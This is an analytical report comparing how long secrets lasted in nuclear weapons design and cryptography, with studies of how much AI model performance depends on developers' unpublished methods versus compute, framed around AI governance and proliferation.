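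Secrecy itself gave the team some hints. One day a secretary hurried round their building to collect notices of a seminar about an isotope, because someone had distributed them before they were declassified. The team concluded that the isotope must be important.

They submitted their final design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of it spent writing reports. They had chosen a plutonium implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem than a uranium gun, which they thought they could have finished much sooner. Their bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a lorry or an aeroplane. Livermore tested the design only by calculation. According to the National Security Archive (2025), Dobson remembered being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

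This is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer protected the basic design, but weaker evidence that three people could have made a bomb. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the work found that more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the figures, and considered the team's confidence in the expected yield unwarranted. Wellerstein (2012), in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment 1967*, stresses that designing a bomb on paper is nothing compared with producing the material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without being killed. Frank, who edited the summary report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done even the design on paper. Livermore hired selectively, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

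In other respects the exercise was harder than a real programme would have been. The team worked mostly part-time and could not discuss its ideas with experienced colleagues. But it started nineteen years after Hiroshima, when it knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of publications to read. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how long the original secret would have lasted if nobody had published anything.

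### Skills that documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the main argument that documents aren't enough in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They think designers' tacit knowledge is so important that the skill might die out if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons for about two generations. People could still build the weapons again, but they would partly have to reinvent them, even with the old diagrams.

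Building the bomb at Los Alamos proved harder than some leading physicists had expected. Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to go there, because building the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the first staffing plans, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the trouble was practical. For example, nobody had ever needed to cast explosives so precisely, and the castings kept developing cracks and bubbles.

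MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics and it took experience to know when to trust them. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers. One of them had tried to write the knowledge down in a secret textbook and given up.

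The last part of the argument concerns the spread of the bomb. If documents were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the first. The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected show the opposite:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Help with the weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No earlier programme to learn from |
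| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen design |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Very little, from Soviet advisers |

Britain is the most interesting case because it had both explicit knowledge and people who had worked on the American bomb. More than twenty British scientists had been at Los Alamos, and they later helped compile a manual from memory so that nobody would have to repeat the American work. The British had to repeat much of it anyway, because the scientists knew what the finished parts should be like but often not how to make them. They also changed the design, because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb.

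These dates are not decisive, because every country in the table also had to produce its own fissile material, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken if plutonium had been available from the start. Governments also gave the work different amounts of money and urgency. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit all this, and also that the first tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the crucial skill can only pass from person to person. The first French and Chinese bombs worked, although apparently neither country had veterans of another programme to help with the design.

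The interviews have a weakness too. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to claim that good judgement comes only from tests. Most had also spent their careers on small, sophisticated warheads with little margin for error, and a crude bomb might need much less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that someone with the material could make one using kitchen mixing bowls and commercially available parts. He later signed a more cautious assessment that the work would need people with experience in several specialities, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried it.

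Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, seems to offer the most sensible compromise. He accepts that tacit knowledge matters but thinks a lack of it is unlikely to stop a programme. It makes early failures more likely and the work slower and more expensive, but newcomers acquire the skill by doing the work, as the Soviet team did. Equipment can also replace some skills. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, for which laboratories now buy a machine instead of relying on a technician with "golden hands".

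### How much was due to the material

Fissile material seems to have been a larger obstacle than design knowledge. Building the plutonium reactors at Hanford took 45,000 workers at its peak, fifteen times the technical staff of Los Alamos. The laboratory that ran the Nth Country Experiment estimated that a plutonium plant would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff, while the experiment's bomb design took three person-years.

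Iraq's programme, which international inspectors took apart after the 1991 Gulf War, fits this pattern but complicates it. Iraq had plenty of money, a thorough collection of published research and much imported equipment, but after some fifteen years it had neither enough fissile material nor a settled design. An Israeli air raid had disabled its reactor in 1981, so it had to rely on enriching uranium, which is generally harder. Inspectors also found that a shortage of skilled people had held back both the enrichment and the design. More plutonium would have helped, but perhaps not immediately.

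Making the fissile material itself takes know-how, some of it secret. Soviet spies stole methods of enriching uranium as well as bomb designs, and Pakistan reportedly acquired its enrichment technology through A. Q. Khan, who had worked for the European company URENCO. Secrecy therefore helped to keep the material scarce while it held, but leaks could undermine controls on the material. For example, the Western allies had bought up most of the world's high-quality uranium ore, and Soviet ore was too poor to produce enriched uranium quickly. But it was good enough for making plutonium, and Fuchs and Hall had described the implosion method that a plutonium bomb needs.

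The small number of nuclear powers is poor evidence that secrecy works, because many countries have not wanted the bomb or have accepted treaties and inspections. The delays in particular programmes are better evidence. Secrecy and missing skills together seem to have delayed a determined state by a few years.

### If plutonium had been for sale

Someone who owns enough computers is like a country that can buy plutonium. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that present controls on AI assume dangerous systems need enormous amounts of computing, and that these controls may fail if that stops being true. Nuclear controls might have failed in the same way if bombs had been easier to make.

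Livermore's early record supports the view that tacit knowledge can remain a barrier even when materials and documents are available. When the laboratory opened in September 1952, it had access to the American stock of fissile material and Los Alamos's documents. But few of its talented physicists had experience designing bombs, and relations with Los Alamos were bad. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that had held the bomb standing. Its first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. A company that bought a huge computing cluster and a stolen set of training documents might have similar trouble.

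The same could be true of researchers' "taste", their sense of which problems are promising, which *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues is largely tacit and difficult to steal. If the leading AI companies are ahead mainly because their best people choose better experiments, an outsider with 10,000 pages of their documents would still need to recruit some of those people, or spend years training others, to catch up.

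This is a serious argument, but Livermore supports it less well than it first appears. The laboratory had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos, and both failed tests used an unusual uranium compound in the hope of making smaller bombs. It took Livermore two and a half years, including the mistakes, to succeed at something new.

Nuclear weapon designers and AI developers also acquire their skills differently. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, and they destroyed any instruments close to the explosion. Designers sometimes got the right answer without knowing why. Someone training a neural network can record almost everything, stop when something goes wrong and try again the next day. This practice requires computing power, so cheap chips give their owner both the material and the means of learning to use it, whereas cheap plutonium would not have given a country the freedom to carry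 out hundreds of nuclear tests. Practice with the largest training runs would remain expensive, however.

Skill may also spread more easily in AI. The Modern War Institute contrasts the bomb scientists, whom the state kept isolated, with an AI industry of private companies and open-source models. AI systems may also be able to teach some of the skill. Allison and Herzog worry that language models could guide inexperienced staff through nuclear work that once needed experts, though they also cite the scholar Montgomery, who doubts that states will easily build new technologies into their nuclear programmes. Models already write much of the code at AI companies, so they should be better at advising on training other models than on casting plutonium.

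A few years' delay helped more in the nuclear case because inspectors and intelligence agencies could use the time. They watch mainly for the production of fissile material, since the final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory that is hard to find. If powerful computers were everywhere, an outsider's AI project might be equally hard to find, and the delay might pass without anyone knowing that the project had started.

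On this evidence, keeping know-how secret might by itself delay a state or a large company by a few years. Nuclear history doesn't show how long it would delay a small group, because no small group is known to have had the plutonium to try. Cryptography is a closer test because its secret methods required no scarce material.

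## What the history of secret cryptography shows

Cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, is mostly mathematics. Anyone who learns a secret method and has a suitable computer can use it, and between the 1970s and the 1990s such computers spread from university machine rooms to ordinary desks.

The parallel with AI isn't exact. A cipher may take only a page to describe, so cryptographic secrets should be harder to contain than AI know-how. On the other hand, very few outsiders worked on cryptography at first. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes cryptography after the Second World War as an almost entirely military technology, like nuclear energy.

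### Public-key cryptography

In the 1960s cryptographers assumed that two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. Armies needed huge numbers of keys, which were hard to manage. James Ellis worked on the problem at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that the assumption seemed so obvious that nobody had reason to question it. Then he came across a wartime telephone company report about a scheme in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, even though the two speakers have never shared a key. One night in bed Ellis realised that something similar must be possible for written messages, and he proved it in a few minutes. He wrote up the proof in January 1970.

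Finding a practical method took GCHQ almost four more years. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it takes the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them. Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. It works like this with very small numbers:

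- Everyone, including the eavesdropper, knows the numbers 2 and 11.
- Alice secretly picks 3. She divides 2³ by 11 and sends the remainder, 8.
- Bob secretly picks 4. He divides 2⁴ by 11 and sends the remainder, 5.
- Alice divides 5³ by 11 and gets the remainder 4. Bob divides 8⁴ by 11 and also gets 4.

They now share a number that neither of them sent. If the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who has seen both messages has no practical way to work out the shared number. The method is one of the most valuable ideas in the history of cryptography, and it can be written down in a few lines.

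Outsiders soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea in June 1976 and published Williamson's method in November. Hellman told Communications of the ACM that the underlying concept came from Ralph Merkle, who became his student. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the scheme now called RSA, which is essentially Cocks's. The general idea had stayed secret for six years, Cocks's method for about three and a half, and Williamson's for two or three. Six people made these discoveries in public, and few others outside governments were working on the subject.

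The insiders misjudged how close the outsiders were to a solution. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's account from the history centre of the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes a classified paper from July 1976 in which Ellis judged that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept work. Diffie and Hellman solved the problem a month later. In October an NSA official described the damage in a memo titled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret".

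The outsiders took only ten months to go from announcing the concept to inventing RSA. GCHQ probably had fewer people working on the problem, but publication also helped the outsiders, because anyone who read the Stanford paper knew what to look for. GCHQ gained little from its head start and was still considering possible applications in December 1977.

GCHQ kept its discovery secret long after the method itself was public. It began to publish its papers only in December 1997, when, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, they showed an "astonishing parallelism" with the academic work. Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography* reports that Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, claimed that the agency had the idea even earlier, a decade before Diffie and Hellman. He gave no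 evidence, but if he was right, the method stayed secret for about ten years instead of six.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In 1975 the US government proposed a standard cipher for banks, companies and its own unclassified data. IBM had designed the cipher with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The algorithm was public, but IBM and the NSA didn't fully explain why they had chosen particular tables of numbers inside it. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in those tables.

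Some of the changes the NSA suggested appear to have made DES stronger. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), they protected it against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that was not widely known at the time. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. In a badly designed cipher, certain differences in the output appear more often than they would by chance, and these patterns give clues about the key. A designer who knows about the attack can choose the cipher's tables to make the patterns very faint.

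The IBM team that designed the DES cipher knew about an attack called differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it around 1990, and IBM then confirmed that it had known all along. The secret lasted about sixteen years, even though DES was public for most of that time. Biham and Shamir also found that DES resisted the attack unusually well and that small changes to its tables would have made it much weaker, so someone looking for the secret could have found traces of it in the published standard.

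Nobody seems to have counted the outsiders who might have found the attack. The field had regular international conferences by the early 1980s, so there were many more such outsiders than in 1976. But they gave much of their attention to public-key methods, and for those who worried about DES, its short key was a more obvious target.

The NSA had pressed for that short key. It wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and settled for 56, according to a declassified agency history cited in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014). Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. Inman later said the aim was to protect companies against everyone except a country that made a dedicated effort to break the code. This relied on computing being too expensive for other attackers, and its price was about to fall for everyone.

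### Secrecy orders, review and export controls

Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, so the NSA could not treat their work as a leak. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering institute that published their papers, warning that it might be breaking the law on arms exports. Stanford's lawyer thought the researchers could legally publish, but told Hellman that if a court found them guilty, "we can't go to jail for you". Hellman and two students went ahead with a conference presentation that October, but Hellman did the talking because the lawyer thought a court case would be harder on the students. By then *Scientific American* had described RSA, and RSA's inventors eventually received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

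Inman, who had just taken over the NSA, first tried to get a law like the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, but the bill had no chance in Congress. He then arranged for researchers to send their papers to the NSA voluntarily before publication, starting in 1980. This arrangement kept very little out of print, though accounts differ on how long it lasted. Inman told Stanford Magazine that it "fell apart" after about a decade, as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes.

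The government could also order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. It gave George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, such an order in 1978 and later lifted it. This power is of little use against researchers who publish their work without applying for a patent.

Stopping the research before it produced anything might have been more effective. The NSA reviewed applications for government research grants that touched on its work, including Rivest's application for a grant that helped pay for RSA. It approved that application because, according to its own history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

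Export controls worked much better, although they restricted products rather than knowledge. Until 1996 American law treated most encryption products as munitions, and a company needed a licence for each foreign customer. According to Diffie and Landau, this also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and producing separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, so many companies sold the weak version everywhere. In 1992 the government agreed to approve certain products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in about a month, but would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key.

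The two algorithms approved under this deal were trade secrets of RSA Data Security. One of them, RC4, dated from 1987. The company kept it secret for seven years, even though its customers had a working copy inside their software, until someone anonymously posted a description of it on the internet in 1994.

Controls on free encryption software failed almost completely. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released an email encryption program called PGP, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Federal prosecutors investigated him and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press published the source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't try to stop it. A student, Daniel Bernstein, also challenged the controls in court, and in 1996 a federal judge in California ruled in his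 case that source code counts as speech under the US Constitution.

The government did not loosen most of its controls on commercial products until January 2000. By then, strong encryption had been public for over twenty years. Bernstein's case helped, but commercial pressure was probably more important. Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) describes Microsoft and other companies pushing to sell their best security products abroad while the NSA and the FBI argued for limits. The NSA came to support looser rules in the late 1990s, according to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015).

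Meanwhile, the agency's worst fears had not come true. Inman recalled that foreign governments and companies adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." AI companies already want new methods, so a leaked one would probably come into use much faster. The closest parallel to the export rules is a limit on what large AI companies may sell. Like those rules, it could work for years after the methods became public, but only while most customers depended on a few suppliers.

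### The elliptic-curve seeds

In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, equations that now help secure much of the web. Part of each equation came from an arbitrary starting number called a seed. The NSA had supplied the seeds but did not explain where they came from, as Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried a great many seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only it could exploit.

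The best available account was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had scrambled a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the exact words. Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* is a 2019 request to NIST, which replied that it had no relevant documents. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a reward for the answer.

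In October 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic gave the problem to an internal version of its model Claude. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee didn't mention the joke sentence, and the model found the answer in under thirty minutes. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the computer's clock time, not from a sentence. The seed for the most widely used curve comes from a clock time of 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda wrote his own version of the procedure and got the same seeds. He calculates that this method would have given the NSA about a billion seeds to choose from, far too few for the kind of sabotage people had feared.

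An ordinary computer could have completed the search years ago. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and every published seed was among the first 7,026 that the generator produced from its starting time, so there were fewer than 450 billion candidates to check. But people were looking for a sentence because of what an insider remembered. A model can try many unlikely explanations with little effort, and this one also started without that false clue.

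Old secrets of this kind are now much less safe. But the seeds were an unusually good target, because a correct guess reproduces a published number exactly and can be confirmed within seconds. Someone who guesses how a company trained its latest model has no such number to check against, so they have to train their own model and see whether it improves, which takes chips and time. The seeds were also a single fact, not a body of know-how. Even so, the reconstruction is incomplete, because the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and Valsorda could not find out why the agency rejected the others.

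### How much depended on the number of outsiders

| Secret | Insiders had it | Outsiders had it | Years | How it ended | Outsiders looking for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 | Rediscovery | A handful |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | 1973 | 1977 | 3½ | Rediscovery | A handful, then more from 1976 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | About 1990 | About 16 | Rediscovery | Unknown, in a growing field |
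| RC4 | 1987 | 1994 | 7 | Leak | Unknown, but many had the software |
| Origin of the seeds | 1997 | 2026 | 29 | Reconstruction by AI | A few enthusiasts |

Secrecy gave the British government a lead of several years when hardly anyone outside was working on the problem, but it achieved much less once there was an open research community. The NSA couldn't delay a conference talk in 1977, and RSA appeared less than a year after outsiders learned that public-key encryption might be possible.

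Differential cryptanalysis doesn't fit this pattern well, since it stayed secret for sixteen years while the field grew. Nor does a report by an NSA cryptographer who attended Eurocrypt, a major academic conference, in 1992. Aaronson's *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers?* quotes the report, which praised the scholarship but found "almost nothing" of interest to the agency because the academics had gone in directions "remarkably far from our own". This is one person's opinion, and Ellis had been badly wrong about outsiders in 1976. But if it is right, many of the NSA's secrets remained undiscovered by a large and talented community sixteen years after Diffie and Hellman's paper. The secret of the seeds lasted even longer, although most experts trusted the curves and few people tried to solve the puzzle.

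A better version of the pattern would count only outsiders who are working on the same problem and have some reason to think it has a solution. The earlier model assumed that every capable group had the same chance of rediscovery each year, but a group looking for something else has almost none. The revised version fits all the cases, though perhaps too easily, because whenever a secret lasts a long time, one can say afterwards that few people must have been looking for it. A proper test would require counting the searchers before knowing how long the secret lasted.

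The evidence is also biased, because historians can only study secrets that came out. The NSA may still have methods from the 1970s that nobody outside the agency has found, and if so, these cases make secrecy look weaker than it is.

Secrecy looks hard to maintain in AI because so many people are working on the same problem. Several large companies are trying to build much the same kind of model, and each learns what is possible from the others' products. They are more like cryptographers just after June 1976 than before it. A method that visibly improves a product might therefore stay secret for only a year or two, if competitors can afford the experiments. A method that leaves no obvious trace, or that solves a problem nobody else is working on, could stay secret for as long as differential cryptanalysis did.

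## How much of AI performance comes from secret methods

Keeping a method secret can set outsiders back only by as much as the method improves performance. Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's unpublished methods, but they can test its models. If two companies train with the same amount of compute and one regularly gets the better model, it must be doing something the other isn't, and the difference in performance roughly measures how much that helps. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, made this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

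### Same compute, different scores

For each model they collected the developer, the release date, the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) made up of hard multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, after a correction for lucky guesses. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, a scale on which going from 90% to 95% counts as much as going from 50% to 68%. On the right:

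- β₀ is a constant.
- C is the model's training compute. The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds.
- δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in. It stands for better methods that the whole field had adopted by then.
- ν depends only on the developer. It stands for whatever makes one company's models consistently better than another's at the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call "secret sauce".
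- ε is the remainder, which differs from model to model.

In the earlier formula for effective compute, E = C × A, the terms δ, ν and ε would all be parts of A, the efficiency of the methods. Dividing any of them by 0.789 and raising 10 to the resulting power gives the equivalent multiple of compute.

Microsoft's ν, for example, is 1.407 relative to a baseline group of small developers. This advantage is equivalent to having about 60 times as many chips, because 10^(1.407 ÷ 0.789) is about 60. Suppose a small developer trains a model on 1,000 chips and it scores 30%. A developer with Microsoft's advantage could expect about 64% from the same chips in the same time. The small developer would need about 60,000 chips to reach that score. The Chinese company DeepSeek has a ν of only 0.282, so its advantage over small developers is equivalent to having 2.3 times as many chips.

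Nvidia has the largest developer factor, about 61. All ten major developers are estimated to be more efficient than the small ones, but the estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are too uncertain to rule out no advantage. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency get 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

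Shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, or a factor of about 3.5 per year. Oddly, all of it came by the end of the middle period in June 2024, with none in the last nine months.

These factors matter most below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best model from the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They also compared the first model to pass a modest score of 15% with the smallest model from a major developer that later passed it, which needed a fiftieth of the compute. The table shows how much each term contributed to the change in log-odds.

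| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute was enough to explain the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which explains the −1.3. Among small models, developers' own methods and shared progress contributed about equally and together made up for a very large reduction in compute.

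The nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute used in the frontier comparison is probably an overestimate. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and Mertens and colleagues used a website's estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. A year after GPT-4.5 came out, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said only that the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ operations. The comparison's starting figure is also low because the top scorer in the data for the starting period is Llama 2 70B, which is much smaller than GPT-4, even though OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023.

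If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, compute grew about 250-fold and added 1.9 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, which would still be far more than any other term. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates and again found that compute was the main driver. Their conclusion therefore looks sound, even if the estimate of 5,000-fold growth looks unreliable.

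### Is the secret sauce secret?

A developer's ν includes everything it does consistently better than others, whether or not anyone keeps it secret. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality data, engineering skill and "teacher models", the larger models that smaller ones learn from in distillation.

Teacher models may explain much of the two largest factors. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs, a method it has published. The compute figure covers only the retraining, so the small model looks extraordinarily efficient. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by other models. It has described the general approach but has not released the text. A rival trying to match either company would mainly need a strong model to learn from.

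Some of ν may also come from tuning models to the benchmark. A model trained on material resembling MMLU-Pro will score well on it without necessarily being better at anything else. The spread between models from the same developer rises from 41 to 186 on a mathematics benchmark, and Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics in particular.

The variation within companies suggests that no firm has a reliable recipe, since Microsoft or Google would presumably use one every time if they had it. Some of the variation must come from models built for special purposes, but some probably occurs because developers can't predict very well how a training run will turn out.

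All this suggests that the factor of 60 overstates what secrecy is worth. But the regression could also understate it, because it attributes some of the effect of know-how to compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that many improvements to model design were valuable mainly because they made larger amounts of compute usable. As runs get bigger, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and communication between chips slows everything down. A company that has solved these problems can train on 100,000 chips, and in the regression its success looks like the effect of having 100,000 chips. An outsider who bought the same chips without knowing the solutions might get much less out of them. The regression can't show how much less, since it includes only runs that produced a model worth releasing.

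The data also exclude what may have been the most valuable secret of the period, the method for training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mertens and colleagues left these models out because nobody had good figures for the compute they use when answering. OpenAI introduced the first one in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though at a much higher cost for each answer. Developers have put a great deal of work into such methods since the data end in March 2025, but nobody has published a comparable regression for them.

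The value of keeping a secret from another large company is better measured by comparing large developers with each other. Mertens and colleagues ran a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers. In that regression, OpenAI's coefficient is 0.29 above DeepSeek's and 0.28 above Google's, while ten times the compute adds 0.467. By the same conversion as before, OpenAI's advantage over each was equivalent to about four times the compute. But the standard error on OpenAI's coefficient alone is 0.35, so there may have been no advantage.

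### How fast methods improve

Another way to estimate the value of secrecy is to measure how quickly methods improve, because the faster they improve, the more extra chips an outsider with old methods needs.

Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in 2024, using language models published between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and both count for more each year. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, it fell by a factor of about 22,000. They still attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to greater scale, because physical compute had grown about a million-fold in the same period.

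*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) warned that nothing in its data directly showed an efficiency gain as large as 22,000-fold. Its formula also assumed that all developers were equally good at any given date, so it could not have detected an advantage that one developer gained from secret methods. Anson Ho, the lead author, calls this assumption "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and reports a criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

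Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the unexplained factor of 22,000 by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous allowances for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total factor was below 100.

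They concluded that most of the gain appears only at large scale. Suppose that, above some minimum, a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) with an old method and C^(−b) with a new one, where b is greater than a. The new method's saving in compute then grows in proportion to C^(1 − a/b). If a/b is 0.7, for instance, the saving doubles whenever compute increases tenfold:

| Chips used with the old method | Saving from the new method | Chips needed with the new method |
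|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2× | 5 |
| 1,000 | 8× | 125 |
| 100,000 | 32× | About 3,100 |

Small outsiders would therefore gain little from a leak of such a method. They would also have trouble discovering it, because in a small experiment it may look like a minor improvement or even a step backwards.

The measurements of Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to the scale of 2023, give a total 3,360-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both have been public for years. Anyone who already uses them gets larger savings as their compute grows, without learning anything new. So a high measured rate of algorithmic progress doesn't mean that companies are producing secrets at the same rate.

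There are two problems with applying this to outsiders. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. The "small" scales in these experiments are also tiny compared with what an outsider can reach. An H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so it would take about 25 seconds to perform 10¹⁶ operations, a scale at which Gundlach and colleagues think a decade of better methods may have been worth only a factor of 20. Eight such chips would take about seven weeks to reach the 1.3 × 10²² operations that the researchers use for 2023. A start-up with one good server is therefore not small by the study's standards, although it is still small by the standards of today's frontier.

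Recent estimates of the overall rate of improvement vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level fell about sixfold a year. The estimate ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on which family of models was used for calibration.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, addressed a question closer to this debate by estimating how fast the compute needed to match a given level of ability falls once somebody has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, he found that it fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he averaged the results. The rate ranged from 2 to about 30,000 across levels of ability, which reduces confidence in these averages. Critics replied that later models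 are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Scher's best guess for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Source | What improved | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the growing scale of the time, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
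| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Methods shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | About 3.5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks | 6 |
| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Scher | Matching a level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

The rows measure different things, which explains only some of the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) uses such a rate to model whether AI research could come to accelerate itself, and the rate was the largest single source of uncertainty in the result.

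On this range, a one-year lead in methods could be worth as much as having 1.6 to 60 times as many chips. The top of the range is misleading, though, because those outsiders were catching up while many developers published their methods and anyone could train on the outputs of leading models. If companies stopped publishing and prevented such training, outsiders would presumably catch up more slowly.

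### Methods or data?

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the improvement in pretraining comes from data. They took a publicly known recipe for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections. At 10¹⁹ operations, changing from the oldest text to the newest was worth a factor of 12.0, and changing from the oldest recipe to the newest was worth 3.7. The oldest collection held web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest held pages picked by a program trained to find those that would improve a model most.

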